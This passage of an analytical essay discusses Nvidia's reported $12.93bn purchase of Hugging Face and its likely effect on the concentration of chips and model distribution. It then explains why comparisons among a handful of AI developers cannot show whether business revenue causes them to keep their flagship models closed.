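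*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies annual sales of about $150 million. Even with rapid growth, those sales are unlikely to be Nvidia's main reason for buying the company. Influence over where developers find and run open models could be worth much more.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would support every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that critics pointed out Nvidia could still make models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware. The newspaper also expects rival chipmakers to rely less on Hugging Face and antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the deal.

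Hugging Face had earlier tried to avoid this kind of dependence. In 2025 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and he has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). Huang says Delangue approached him about the sale. The purchase could keep models open while further concentrating the supply of chips and the distribution of models. The claim does not account for the possibility that openness and concentration increase together.

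### Why the comparisons cannot prove cause

Economists often estimate an effect by comparing changes in a group the cause reached with changes in a similar group it did not reach. With ten developers, a single company can reverse the result. Anthropic, Mistral and IBM earn their money mainly from businesses. If Mistral counts as open, only Anthropic among the three keeps its flagship closed, or 33 percent. Among the other seven, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed, or 29 percent, so business customers seem to make closure slightly more likely. That count treats Meta as open, but its flagship was closed in May 2026. Counting Meta as closed raises the second figure to three in seven, or 43 percent, and business customers then seem to make closure less likely.

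Several events between November 2022 and March 2023 could each have led OpenAI to withhold information. ChatGPT became popular, Google and Anthropic prepared rival chatbots, Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, and programmers and artists filed some of the first copyright suits over generative AI. Anthropic released Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. These events happened too close together to separate their effects.

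The developers also react to one another, so none of them is a true control group. OpenAI's interest in open weights grew after DeepSeek's success, and Meta returned to open weights after Chinese models succeeded. A researcher who treated OpenAI as unaffected by DeepSeek's decision to release open weights would underestimate how much one company's openness affects the rest of the industry.

A technical lead may also explain both business revenue and secrecy. Businesses pay most for the strongest models, so a developer that takes the lead gains business customers and has more valuable research to keep secret. Business revenue would then appear to have made Anthropic secretive, even if its technical lead was responsible for both.

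A better test would need an event that cut one developer's business revenue but left its rivals, models and legal risks unchanged. The US government's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in early 2026 came close, because it threatened the company's sales for reasons unrelated to research competition. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing, so researchers could not measure how a fall in revenue would affect its openness.
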